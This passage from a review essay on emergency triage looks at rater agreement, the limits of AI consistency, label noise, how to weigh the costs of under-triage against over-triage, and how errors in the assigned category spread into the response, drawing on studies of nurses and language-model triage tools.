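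The mix of patients also affects kappa. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* tested GPT-5.2 on 50 cases. The model got 72% right and had a weighted kappa of 0.90, against 0.83 and 0.84 for two experienced nurses. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models from 2025 on 39,375 real patients in Thessaloniki. The best two assigned the same triage level as the physicians for 61.7% of patients, but their weighted kappa was only 0.47. Kappa may be lower there partly because real patients cluster in a few levels, while test cases often cover the whole scale, and raters agree more easily on the rough order of cases that differ widely. A kappa from a set of test cases is therefore a poor guide to the kappa a hospital would see.

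### Nurses who agree on the wrong level

For *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015), Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues gave 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals the 30 standard cases from the ESI handbook. The nurses could consult a printed copy of the algorithm. Their agreement was good by the usual conventions, at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters.

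Yet the nurses gave the handbook's answer 59.6% of the time. They under-triaged 26.8% of the cases and over-triaged 13.6%. Accuracy was lowest for the most urgent cases, at 42.8% for level 1 and 47.8% for level 2. For one level-1 patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever, 68 of the 69 nurses chose a less urgent level. Agreement was highest, at 0.84, in a hospital whose nurses got 35% of the level-1 answers right. After the test, 78% of all the nurses felt confident or very confident about their ratings.

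Jordi and colleagues doubt that written cases are the best way to judge triage skill. But the result does show that raters can agree with each other and still misjudge the same kind of patient, in this case those in severe respiratory distress.

### Does consistency make an AI safer?

People often recommend AI triage on the ground that software does not get tired and does not vary from one shift to the next. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

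1. Nurses are inconsistent, so the same patient can get different levels from different nurses.
2. When two nurses disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
3. An AI gives the same case the same level every time.
4. Therefore an AI makes fewer errors than nurses and is safer.

There is good evidence that nurses triage inconsistently. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) reviews studies of several scales. In the largest group of raters, 423 Swedish nurses triaged 18 written cases with a simple kappa of 0.46. Some of this variation comes from differences in caution. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* (Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how severe a case must be before each telephone nurse sends an emergency vehicle, and separates this threshold from other disagreement. Replacing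 the nurses with one AI would remove the differences in threshold, but the AI's single threshold might be too high for everyone.

When each case has one correct level and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If two nurses disagree on 40% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 40%. But if they never disagree, their shared error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%.

How consistently an AI classifies the same case varies by system. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* ran six models three times on 50 cases. The share of cases given the same category in all three runs ranged from 78% for Claude to 96% for a system labelled AQ. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked three newer models the same 150 respiratory questions twice. It found major inconsistencies in triage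 for 1.3% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% with Grok 4.1.

Even if the AI were perfectly consistent, the conclusion would not follow. The AI's levels would also have to be right at least as often as the nurses' levels, and giving the AI the same case repeatedly cannot test that.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a tool's consistency and accuracy can differ. The study compared two tools designed to advise patients before they reach hospital. In one, GPT-5.2 did the whole task, including choosing the ESI level. In the other, a statistical model used a fixed list of facts about the patient to choose the level, and a language model did most of the rest, including suggesting a diagnosis, advising the patient and writing a summary for clinicians. The researchers ran each tool 20 times on 40 cases to measure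 consistency. They then compared the tools' levels with those that triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 real patients, all of whom the hospital had admitted.

| | GPT-5.2 tool | Statistical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of runs giving a case its most common level | 85% | 100% |
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse's level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse's level | 29.5% | 27.4% |
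| Level-1 patients put at level 3 or lower | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The statistical tool always gave the same case the same triage level, but it put nearly half of the level-1 patients at least two levels too low. The comparison favored this tool, because the researchers had fitted its model to the same 10,030 patients. The tools differed in several ways, so the study does not prove that consistency reduced accuracy. But a hospital that chose the more consistent tool would have had more than twice the under-triage.

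One of the 40 cases was a woman in her twenties with fever, headache, body aches and a stiff neck. The nurse had recorded level 1. The GPT-5.2 tool listed meningitis as a possibility in all 20 runs but assigned level 2 each time, one level too low by the nurse's standard. Anyone who reran the case to check the level would have got the same answer and been reassured. The statistical tool included a question about a stiff neck in only 2 of its 20 runs and put her at level 3.

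The nurse may have been wrong. Level 1 is for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, and a patient with suspected meningitis who is stable for now fits the definition of level 2. But the nurse had seen the woman and measured her vital signs, while the tools had only her history. Heerschap and colleagues describe such cases as disagreements with the recorded level, not proven errors. The 20 identical answers are no evidence about who was right, because they amount to one opinion repeated 20 times. Twenty nurses who had assessed her separately would have given at least partly independent opinions.

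Rerunning a tool on identical input is an easy test of consistency, because real patients with the same illness describe it differently. When Heerschap and colleagues replaced the free-text complaint with a standard code for the same patients, the GPT-5.2 tool's under-triage rose from 13.1% to 27.6%. The codes are coarser than the original text, which probably explains much of the change. But a tool that gives stable answers to one description of a case can still answer differently when the case is described another way.

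A system can be both consistent and accurate. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes one that carries out a written triage guideline step by step. It gave the correct urgency band on all ten runs for 47 of 50 cases, and was never wrong on all ten runs for the same case. A variant that read the same guideline as a whole was right on all ten runs for only 43 cases and wrong on all ten for one. Its consistency score was almost as high (0.970 against 0.974), so the consistency scores alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

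Consistent errors can be easier to correct. If a hospital finds that its software always assigns a certain kind of patient too low a level, it can correct the error for all of them at once, which is hard to do with the lapses of tired nurses. Until someone finds the error, though, every such patient gets the wrong level at every hospital that uses the software.

### Learning from nurses' labels

Developers often train triage models on the levels that nurses recorded, because hospitals have many of these records. A model can learn the nurses' mistakes along with their skill. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* distinguishes random errors in labels, such as those a tired person makes, from errors that follow a pattern, such as those of someone who misunderstands a category. Random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of cases, so a model can end up more reliable than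 the individual nurses. Patterned errors do not cancel out, so if the Swiss nurses had labelled the training data, the model would have learned to put the breathless patient with lung disease at a less urgent level, and more data from the same nurses would have reinforced the error. In the same way, a model could learn the higher rate of under-triage that Sax and colleagues found among Black patients.

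Scoring the model against nurses' labels hides the problem. A model that copied the Swiss nurses would be scored as correct for that patient, while one that chose level 1 would be penalized for over-triage.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 visits to a children's hospital, treating the nurses' ESI levels as the correct answers. On 353 other visits, the model's disagreement with the nurses fell from 51.7% before training to 25.9% after the most successful stage. Training on cases from the ESI handbook helped less, and that version still over-triaged 36.7% of patients by the nurses' standard. The small number of handbook cases, 245, may fully explain the difference. But the model would also have learned local habits from the hospital's records, and the researchers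 acknowledge that models trained on such labels may reproduce existing practice. They report that over-triage at ESI level 3 routinely exceeds 25% at that hospital.

Physicians have reviewed 100 of the test cases so far and agreed with the nurse's level in 74. If the physicians were right and these cases are typical, the nurses were wrong about 26% of the time. The model also disagreed with the nurses about 26% of the time. Its true error rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if it departed from the nurses only where they were wrong and always chose the right level when it did, to about 52%, if it copied all their mistakes and departed from them only where they were right. Its score against the nurses' labels would be the same in either case. The physicians will go on to review all 353 cases, and their verdicts on the disagreements should narrow that range.

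## The unequal costs of under-triage and over-triage

Almost any classifier will miss fewer emergencies if its operators let it label more cases urgent, but it will also raise more false alarms. To choose a balance, a service has to decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. It can then calculate the best balance from that ratio and its measured error rates.

### From two costs to a threshold

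Suppose a dispatcher or an AI estimates a probability *p* that a caller has an emergency. Let C_under be the harm of giving an emergency the ordinary response, and C_over the harm of giving a non-emergency the urgent response. Each is the extra harm compared with the right response for that patient.

- The urgent response is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over.
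- The ordinary response is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_under.

The urgent response is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which gives the rule:

give the urgent response when *p* > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

The threshold for sending an ambulance with sirens depends only on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, the service should use sirens whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, even for a caller who has a 95% chance of not needing them. The threshold rises to 16.7% if a missed emergency is 5 times as bad, and to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which few developers of dispatch models have checked. It also leaves out the option of passing the case to a person, which has drawbacks of its own.

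Where a service draws the line between urgent and non-urgent calls implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if the service has never discussed the ratio. In Nicoletta and colleagues' grouping, Quebec treats P3 calls as urgent and P4 calls as non-urgent. Crews found 14.1% of P3 patients and 6.3% of P4 patients unstable or potentially unstable. By the rule, that dividing line makes sense if a miss is between about 6 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the average P4 call would count as urgent too. The estimate is rough, because each priority mixes patients at different risk and some "potentially unstable" patients can safely wait for an ordinary ambulance.

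The ratio can also decide which classifier is best. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared nurses with two older language models at recognising critically ill patients. The published rates imply about 129 critical cases among 1,500. The last two rows below add up the errors, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost:

| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
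|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 82.9% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| Critical cases missed | 81 | 22 | 3 |
| False alarms | 1 | 27 | 213 |
| Total cost at 5 to 1 | 406 | 137 | 228 |
| Total cost at 20 to 1 | 1,621 | 467 | 273 |

The study favours ChatGPT 4o for its balance of sensitivity and specificity. That is the right choice if a miss is less than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, Grok 3 does less harm, even though 63% of its alarms were false.

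### What a target rate implies

Trauma services usually set target error rates instead of a cost ratio. In field triage, an ambulance crew decides whether to take an injured patient to a trauma centre, which has specialist surgeons on call, or to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets as at most 5% under-triage, the share of seriously injured patients who go to ordinary hospitals, and at most 35% over-triage, the share of patients with lesser injuries who go to trauma centres.

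A target like this does not correspond to any one cost ratio. Suppose crews can raise sensitivity from 94% to 95%, and so meet the 5% limit, only by taking another 4% of the less injured patients to trauma centres. The effect on 1,000 patients depends on how many are seriously injured:

| Seriously injured | Extra serious cases caught | Extra unnecessary trips | Trips per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
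| 13.2% | 1.3 | 35 | 26 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 39 | 196 |

A region that makes this change is treating a miss as at least 26 times as bad as an unnecessary trip in the first case, and 196 times in the second. In general:

implied ratio = [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ rise in sensitivity)

The last term comes from the classifier's trade-off curve, which shows the false-alarm rate at each level of sensitivity. A classifier that separates patients better usually needs fewer false alarms to gain the last point of sensitivity, so the same target implies a lower ratio. A more complex algorithm may not separate patients better. In *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a simulation on American and Swedish trauma records, a modern machine-learning method did no better than logistic regression, a much older technique. Copying the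 5% limit into a field where emergencies are rarer means adopting a different value judgement.

The recommended limits have changed over time. Dami and colleagues cite older American College of Surgeons recommendations of 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. A checklist from Iowa HHS, the state's health department, retains a later criterion with an "optimal goal of less than 5 percent undertriage". The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to review both error rates for trauma team activation, but that standard sets no limit for either. In response to a question about whether older under-triage requirements still apply, the College's *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* says to use only the 2022 version. Team activation, which determines whom the hospital summons, is also a separate decision from field triage, which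 determines where the ambulance goes.

The evidence behind the field triage targets justifies a low limit on under-triage, but it does not establish that the limit should be 5% instead of 3% or 10%. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower mortality in hospital, and 25% lower mortality over a year, at top-level trauma centres than at ordinary hospitals. For older adults, some studies found a benefit and others found none. If older patients do benefit less, missing them does less harm, and a single limit for all ages is hard to defend.

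Few regions come near the target. The review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14–34%. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario and found that 63.5% of the severely injured went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Distance explains some of this, because the province's rules send an ambulance past local hospitals only if the drive to a trauma centre is under 30 minutes. New triage criteria cut under-triage by 15.2% immediately, but it then rose by 2.4% a year.

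Ontario met the 35% limit on over-triage if the rate is the share of patients with minor injuries who went to a trauma centre (12.3%), but not if it is the share of patients arriving at a trauma centre who had minor injuries (52.9%). The rate also depends on the reference standard. *Cribari, does it apply in real time?* applied two methods to the same 552 team activations at an American trauma centre and got over-triage rates of 73% and 56%.

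A very high over-triage rate can still be reasonable. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* (2026) reports rates from 81.1% to 95.2% at the country's four main trauma centres. If missing a serious injury is 20 times as bad as activating the team unnecessarily, the team should turn out for any child with more than a 4.8% chance of serious injury, so an 81% over-triage rate could be acceptable. At the centre with the 95.2% rate, the average child had a 4.8% chance, which is right at the threshold. Unless all the children had the same risk, some were below the threshold, and activating the team for them did more harm than good under this assumption.

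### What the errors do to patients

A ratio such as 20 to 1 should be based on what happens to misclassified patients, but the evidence on that is patchy. In emergency departments, the average delays are small. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 5.3 million Californian visits from their earlier study. After adjustment for other factors, under-triaged high-acuity patients received care 8 minutes later on average than correctly triaged ones, though that average may still include some dangerous waits. The under-triaged patients also had more chronic illness and took more high-risk drugs, so adjustment may not have made the groups fully comparable.

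Over-triage also slowed care. Low-acuity patients assigned too high a level had a 3-minute delay and stayed 42 minutes longer than those assigned the right level. This is likely because many departments send low-acuity patients to a fast-track area, which over-triaged patients never reach. If the wrong level caused the longer stay, every 100 such patients occupied the department for an extra 70 hours.

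In trauma care, under-triage looks worse than over-triage. Tignanelli (2017) used data from a statewide quality programme to study patients who met the College's criteria for a full trauma team. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, reports that 30% of Tignanelli's patients who did not get the full team died, compared with 21% of those who were correctly triaged. The German study itself had only a few under-triaged patients, and none of them died.

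Figures like these could help set a ratio. If the missing team caused the whole difference of 9 percentage points, about one extra patient died for every 11 misses. A ratio of 20 to 1, based on deaths alone, would then imply that about one person dies for every 220 unnecessary activations. That death rate seems too high for a quiet day, when the surgeons would otherwise have been waiting for work, so the ratio should be higher on such a day. But the patients who did not get the team may have been more likely to die anyway, in which case this calculation overstates the harm of a miss.

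Dami and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown that under-triage by ambulance dispatchers affects patients' outcomes, and that the evidence that faster ambulances help was weak except in cardiac arrest. Evidence is also limited for AI triage in primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of its studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but several covered fewer than 1,000 assessments, too few to rule out rare deaths.

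### Projected errors with AI triage

In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna published *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review and meta-analysis that estimates how AI might change both kinds of error. They pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an area under the curve of 0.874 for AI models that predict critical illness or deterioration. Conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80 in the same studies. These scores measure only how well each method ranks patients by risk, so they don't determine where to set the threshold or how many errors of each kind will occur.

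Ashour and El-Banna estimated those numbers by applying sensitivities and specificities, from studies that reported them, to a hypothetical 10,000 emergency visits. When a study gave no prevalence, they typically assumed that 5–10% of patients were critically ill. In these scenarios, AI-assisted triage missed 12–38 fewer critical cases than standard triage and raised 45–120 more false alarms.

These figures are projections, not observed hospital results. Taken at face value, they imply between 1 and 10 extra false alarms for each extra critical case caught, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. If missing a critical case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, AI-assisted triage would be better throughout that range. If it is only twice as harmful, AI-assisted triage might be worse. The underlying studies are weak, since only one of the 14 prediction-model studies had a low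 risk of bias. The scenarios also assume that each additional error adds the same amount of work, but in a crowded department the 120th false alarm would probably add more than the first.

### Is it always right to err towards urgency?

The usual advice to choose the more urgent category when in doubt is often right for one patient considered alone, since a miss can kill someone and a false alarm only wastes a trip. It fails as a general policy because ambulances and beds are limited. If a nurse puts everyone in the waiting room at level 2, a patient with a heart attack gets no priority over the others.

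The threshold rule can include this effect. Suppose again that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, and that on a busy night each urgent response has a 10% chance of delaying help for another emergency, which would do as much harm as a miss. That adds 2 units of expected harm, whether or not the first patient needed the urgent response. Sending it is now worthwhile only when 20*p* > (1 − *p*) + 2, or when *p* is above 14.3%. If the chance of delaying another emergency is 50%, the threshold rises to 52%. A caller with a 10% chance of an emergency should therefore get an urgent response on a quiet afternoon but an ordinary one on a busy night.

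Planners already reason this way about helicopters. *Nine golden codes* looked for dispatch codes that would produce 10 to 20 flights or rapid-response car trips a day, because its authors judged that the region's five air ambulance teams could manage two to four each. The chosen codes, for which the team reached the patient or gave treatment that ordinary crews cannot give at least 70% of the time, produced 17 dispatches a day. As a probability threshold, 70% would mean that an unnecessary dispatch is more than twice as bad as a missed one. That is plausible only because the patient still gets an ordinary ambulance and a team that is already out cannot go to anyone else.

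Mass-casualty incidents are the extreme case. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* warns that over-triage can take resources from casualties who would benefit more. The best-known evidence comes from the surgeon Eric Frykberg, who compared ten terrorist bombings and found that death rates among critically injured survivors were higher where over-triage was higher. Ten events are a very small sample, and some had so few critically injured survivors that one or two deaths would change the rate considerably. The bombings also differed in size, injuries and nearby hospitals. An attack that overwhelmed local hospitals could have led to both hurried sorting and more deaths, even if over-triage itself killed nobody. The correlation fits the claim that over-triage can kill when capacity runs out, but it cannot show how often that happens. Newgard and colleagues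 exclude mass-casualty events from their guideline, so its 35% limit does not apply to them.

There is some evidence that labeling fewer patients as urgent can help an ordinary hospital. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe three American emergency departments where software suggested a triage level and nurses made the final decision. After the departments adopted the software, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes while visits rose 9.6%, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. The study was a before-and-after comparison, and several of its authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher. Whether patients benefited also depends on how many of the additional patients placed at the low levels were seriously ill.

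### Who should set the ratio?

The people who choose a threshold are often held responsible for only one kind of error. A dispatcher who sends an ordinary ambulance to a heart attack can expect an inquiry. If the dispatcher sends an ambulance with sirens on to a sprained ankle and a stroke patient across town waits ten minutes longer, nobody is likely to connect the two. An AI developer also has an incentive to over-triage, since it may be sued over a missed emergency but does not pay for the extra ambulances.

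Official targets can also encourage over-triage. The American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST) explains that the College monitored under-triage against a 5% limit but only suggested a typical range for over-triage, even though one study put the cost of over-triage above $130 million. Ashour and El-Banna found that symptom checkers for the public caught over 90% of urgent conditions but produced more over-triage. Fear of blame could explain this result, but so could the software's inability to examine anyone. Fear of blame is not the only influence on triage, because the nurses in the paediatric study missed most of the critical cases and raised almost no false alarms.

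Sometimes an outside body sets the trade-off between under-triage and over-triage for its own reasons. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, the police required sirens for every medical call from a public place, as a security measure. Such calls made up 23% of the unnecessary siren runs that Dami and colleagues counted. The dispatch centre dropped the requirement in 2012 and went back to medical criteria.

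Even the financial value of the same tool depends on how costs are counted. Levin and colleagues calculated how much a full hospital could pay, without reducing its operating margin, for software that raised its throughput by 5%. They produced two figures, both of which exclude harm to patients. The figure was $66.02 a visit from hospital management's perspective, where most costs are fixed. It was $4.69 with the method that policy analysts use, which assigns a constant cost to every visit.

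The threshold should be set by a body that is accountable both for patients the system misses and for patients who wait longer because of false alarms. For an ambulance service, that could be the medical director, with public oversight. Before an emergency, nobody knows which of those patients they will be, so everyone has a reason to want the threshold that does the least total harm. Developers can let the service apply its own threshold by supplying a probability as well as a category.

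A service that doesn't publish how it weighs a missed heart attack against wasted ambulance trips is still applying a ratio, as Quebec's dividing line shows, and keeping it unstated prevents patients and doctors from objecting to it. Some officials will be reluctant to publish the number because it looks callous and could be quoted in court. The service should decide in advance how the threshold will change as ambulances run short, because a dispatcher on a busy night has no time to work it out.

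## How a wrong category becomes a wrong response

When a service has two categories and two responses, a single ratio is enough to compare the harm of the two possible errors. With more categories, the harm from confusing any two depends on the response the table lists for each. A manager who edits the table can therefore change which of two classifiers is safer, even if both still assign the same labels.

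### Expected loss

The expected loss is the average harm per case from wrong responses:

expected loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*i*) × P(*j* | *i*) × L(*i*, r(*j*))

Here *i* is the true category and *j* is the category the classifier assigns. P(*i*) is the share of all cases that belong in *i*, and P(*j* | *i*) is the share of those cases that the classifier puts in *j*. The response table lists r(*j*) as the response for *j*. L(*i*, r(*j*)) is the harm of giving that response to a patient who belongs in *i*. We multiply the three terms for every pair of categories and add the results.

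The assigned category affects the loss only through the response it triggers. If categories *i* and *j* trigger the same response, mistaking one for the other adds no loss.

Suppose that 500 of a service's 10,000 cases are emergencies, 2,500 are urgent and 7,000 are minor. Two classifiers sort them like this:

| True category | A: emergency | A: urgent | A: minor | B: emergency | B: urgent | B: minor |
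|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | 400 | 80 | 20 | 480 | 18 | 2 |
| **Urgent** | 100 | 2,250 | 150 | 500 | 1,900 | 100 |
| **Minor** | 70 | 630 | 6,300 | 350 | 1,400 | 5,250 |

Classifier A is right 89.5% of the time and B only 76.3%. Now suppose that each category has its own response and that the service has agreed on the harm of each mismatch, using the kind of outcome evidence discussed in the previous section:

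| True category | Emergency response | Urgent response | Minor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| **Urgent** | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Minor** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One step down from emergency to urgent costs 20, while two steps up from minor to emergency cost only 2. The total losses over the 10,000 cases are:

- **A:** (80 × 20) + (20 × 100) + (100 × 1) + (150 × 5) + (70 × 2) + (630 × 1) = 5,220
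- **B:** (18 × 20) + (2 × 100) + (500 × 1) + (100 × 5) + (350 × 2) + (1,400 × 1) = 3,660

B makes more than twice as many errors as A but does 30% less harm, mainly because A gives 20 emergencies the minor response. Accuracy favours A because it counts every error equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that judging a court system by accuracy would give a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release the same weight.

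Now suppose the manager decides to give the emergency response to both of the top categories. The classifiers assign the same labels as before, but the totals change:

| Response table | A | B | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each category has its own response | 5,220 | 3,660 | 0 |
| Emergency and urgent both get the emergency response | 6,500 | 6,600 | 2,500 |

A is now slightly better than B. The 80 emergencies that A labelled urgent now get the right response, which avoids 1,600 units of harm, while B made only 18 such errors. B also labelled 1,400 minor cases as urgent, and each of these now causes 2 units of harm instead of 1. But B would be ahead again if giving an emergency the minor response caused 106 units of harm instead of 100.

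The perfect classifier's 2,500 units come entirely from the table, which sends an emergency response to 2,500 people who needed only an urgent one.

The ranking also depends on how common emergencies are. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends taking the error rates from the test data but setting P(*i*) to the mix of cases expected in use. Under the original table, A loses an average of 7.2 units per emergency and B loses 1.1, but A does better on urgent and minor cases. If urgent cases stay at 25%, A does less harm overall once emergencies fall below about 2.5% of cases. This assumes that each classifier's error rates within a category stay the same in the new setting, which a service would have to check.

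### Loss tables inside published scores

Some published scores include an easily overlooked loss table. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite triage programs over many generations and kept the ones that scored best. For hospital cases, part of the score was "range accuracy", which also counts a level one step too urgent as correct. The best program chose the exact ESI level for 62.0% of 2,000 test cases and had a range accuracy of 77.0%, so about 15% of patients were counted as successes despite getting a level one step too urgent. Counting these cases as correct is defensible for a single patient, but a hospital with few free beds might not want to select programs that way.

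*IyawoBench v2.0* states its losses and applies three sets of them to the same Nigerian test cases. The emergency-focused set penalises missed emergencies heavily and needless referrals lightly. Under this set, a rule that referred every patient immediately had a lower average loss (0.70) than the best of three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91). Under the set meant for hospitals near capacity, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies, had the lowest average loss (1.31), barely better than a rule that sent every patient to hospital that day (1.33).

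The third, "balanced" set reportedly put Llama 3.3 70B ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a loss of 1.86 against 1.91. But the benchmark's own error counts and loss table give 0.91–1.00 for Llama and 0.71–0.90 for Claude, so Llama's lead is doubtful.

### Errors that are absorbed or amplified

An error is absorbed when the patient gets the right response anyway, and amplified when a small labeling error leads to a large change in care. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* notes that patients at ESI levels 1 and 2 get a room immediately, while those at level 3 often wait hours. Putting a level-1 patient at level 2 may make little difference, but putting a level-2 patient at level 3 can add hours to the wait. For this reason, the researchers merged the five levels into three before counting errors. In a department so crowded that level-2 patients also wait,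 both errors would matter.

A separate protocol can also absorb an error. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined 5,929 Californian patients with one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a STEMI, a severe type of heart attack that shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG). They estimated that 36.7% were under-triaged. After adjustment for other factors, the typical times from arrival were:

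| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Head scan ordered | 12.8 min | 15.2 min |
| Bleeding around the brain | Blood-pressure drug ordered | 85.0 min | 118.3 min |
| Torn aorta | Chest scan ordered | 37.2 min | 46.1 min |
| Torn aorta | Beta blocker ordered | 30.7 min | 48.3 min |
| Torn aorta | Patient left the department | 295 min | 359 min |

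The longer stay for a torn aorta could be serious. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5–2% of patients with a tear near the heart die each hour after symptoms begin. But patients with unusual symptoms are harder to triage and to diagnose, so the wrong triage level may not have caused all of the delay.

For STEMI, the difference in time to an ECG was under a minute. All 21 departments had a protocol that let triage nurses get a rapid ECG whatever level they assigned. The ECG did not depend on the assigned level, *j*, so an error in *j* could not delay it.

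This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' rules counted STEMI patients as under-triaged if they reached the catheter laboratory, where doctors open the blocked artery, within an hour but were not triaged at level 1. Patients usually need an early ECG to get there that quickly, so the rules put some of the fastest-treated patients in the under-triaged group. That may be why this group got ECGs slightly sooner than the correctly triaged patients.

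At other hospitals, patients given too low an urgency level have sometimes waited longer for care. *Evaluation of the Manchester triage system for patients with acute coronary syndrome* describes a Canadian study of over 3,000 heart-attack patients, half of whom were assigned one of the three least urgent levels. A low level was associated with a median delay of 4.4 minutes to the ECG and 15.1 minutes to clot-dissolving treatment.

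A category often selects several parts of a response at once, and a wrong category can change some of them without changing others. Gude, Valentin and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay, primary hospital admission*, followed 3,546 Danish stroke patients who had called for help within three hours of their first symptoms. Dispatchers recognised 2,645 of the strokes and filed the other 901 under a different complaint. Of those 901 patients, 69% still got the most urgent ambulance response, because the wrong complaint had the same urgency.

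But in Denmark the category also gives the ambulance crew a short description of the case. A crew that suspects a stroke phones a neurologist, who may send the patient past the nearest emergency department to a hospital that can treat strokes. The two groups fared differently:

| | Stroke recognised | Stroke missed |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent ambulance response | 99.2% | 69.0% |
| Went first to a hospital that could treat the stroke | 85.8% | 74.5% |
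| Received a clot-dissolving drug | 46.7% | 37.7% |

Patients whose stroke was missed took 33 minutes longer on average to reach the hospital department treating their stroke. When Gude and colleagues adjusted for the urgency of the ambulance response, the difference in ambulance arrival times disappeared, but 27 minutes of the total delay remained. Much of the remaining delay probably came from patients who went to the wrong hospital first. Among patients who were later transferred, those with a missed stroke spent over 100 minutes longer at the first hospital than those with a recognised stroke.

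Some of these patients may have had symptoms that would have misled the crew whatever the dispatcher wrote. Still, a service that measured only ambulance speed would conclude that most of the missed strokes did no harm.

### Later checks that rely on the first label

The Danish crews also spent about two minutes longer at the scene when the dispatcher had missed the stroke, even after adjustment for the urgency of the response. Gude and colleagues suggest that crews without a warning take longer to think of a stroke. A label that names the wrong condition could do more damage, because it may lead the next person away from the right one. Psychologists call it anchoring when people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) lists triage labels among the possible causes, though it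 notes that a first figure can help if it is a well-founded estimate of how common a disease is.

The best evidence from real patients comes from Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*. They studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients who had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Such patients may simply be having a flare-up of heart failure, but they may also have a blood clot in the lung. In 4.1% of visits, the reason the triage nurse recorded for the visit mentioned heart failure. After adjustment, the results were:

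| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if tested | 90 min | 75 min |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If the nurses had mentioned heart failure only when a clot was less likely, the 30-day figures should have been lower too. They were about the same, which suggests that doctors found some clots late because of the note. But the confidence interval allows for a true risk about a fifth lower in the first group. The patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was back, in which case the note had no effect. Ly and colleagues did not establish whether the delays harmed anyone. They suggest giving doctors the symptoms instead of a diagnosis, which a triage AI could easily do.

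There is less evidence from ambulance care. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) found three studies that reported anchoring. They concerned blood transfusion, patients who later had to move to intensive care, and end-of-life decisions, so none tested the effect of a dispatch code.

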